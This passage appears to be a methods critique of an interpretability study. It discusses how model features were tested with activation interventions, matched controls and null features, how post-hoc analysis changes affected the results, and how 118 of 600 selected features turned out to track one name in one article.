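The result also depends on the intervention. When the researchers activated features where they were normally inactive, 65% were supported, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. The researchers ran no matched controls for the activation test, so some features may have passed it because of a general disturbance.

The 16 rejected nulls were easy to reject because none had an enrichment above 1.2, against a threshold of 4. The strongest real features scored between 137 and 187. Harder nulls would make the descriptive test more convincing, but they couldn't show what a feature does. The unsupported features are associated with their tokens but lack evidence of a specific effect, and a null feature with no association is the wrong comparison for testing that effect.

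The researchers fixed their analysis before the first run with matched controls, which supported 46% of the features and 7% of the controls. They then made seven changes, all listed in the paper, including a new definition of a feature's concept and a stricter rule for the controls. The share of supported features hardly moved, so that result doesn't seem to depend on the changes. The control rate fell to 0.5%, but that figure is less secure because the researchers chose the stricter rule after seeing the first result.

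They also excluded 191 features whose tokens were too rare in the test text. Counting these as unsupported would lower the 45% to 31%. Of the 191, 118 shared one token, the "send" in "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in one article of the text used for selection and never in the test text. Ranking by association had filled almost a fifth of the 600 places with features for one name in one document. A researcher who finds a feature for deception in the same way should check how many independent documents or conversations it fires in before intervening on it.
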